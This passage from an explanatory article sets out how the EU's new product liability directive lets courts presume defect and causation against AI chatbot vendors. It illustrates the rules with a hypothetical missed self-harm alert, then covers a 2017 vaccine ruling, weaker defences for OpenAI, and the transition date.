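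The second is a set of presumptions, which the court accepts unless the company disproves them:

| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or the damage came from an obvious malfunction |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect |
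| A defect, a causal link or both | The claimant faces excessive difficulty, for example because the technology is complex, and shows that what they have to prove is likely |

Suppose a teenager in France tells Tern about a plan to harm themselves, no alert reaches the parents, and the teenager is seriously injured. The directive gives an outside auditor no right to Tern's records, but the auditor's scripted tests could help make the family's claim plausible. The court could then order the vendor to disclose its alert logs. If the vendor refused, the court would presume a defect. If the court also decided that this kind of injury typically follows from a missed alert, it would presume that the defect caused the injury. The vendor could rebut that second presumption by showing that the injury happened two minutes after the message, too soon for anyone to have acted on an alert.

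European courts already had some freedom to reason this way. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2017 ruling on vaccine injuries, in which the EU's highest court let national judges infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. Such a finding determines who pays for one injury, so an auditor should not cite it as scientific evidence that the product harms people in general.

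Several arguments OpenAI has used in California would be weaker under the directive. A company cannot limit its liability to an injured person through its terms of use, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce that liability. A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

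The old rules from 1985 continue to apply to products that were on the market before 9 December 2026. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but OpenAI often replaces the models behind it. Courts will probably have to decide when an updated chatbot counts as a new product.
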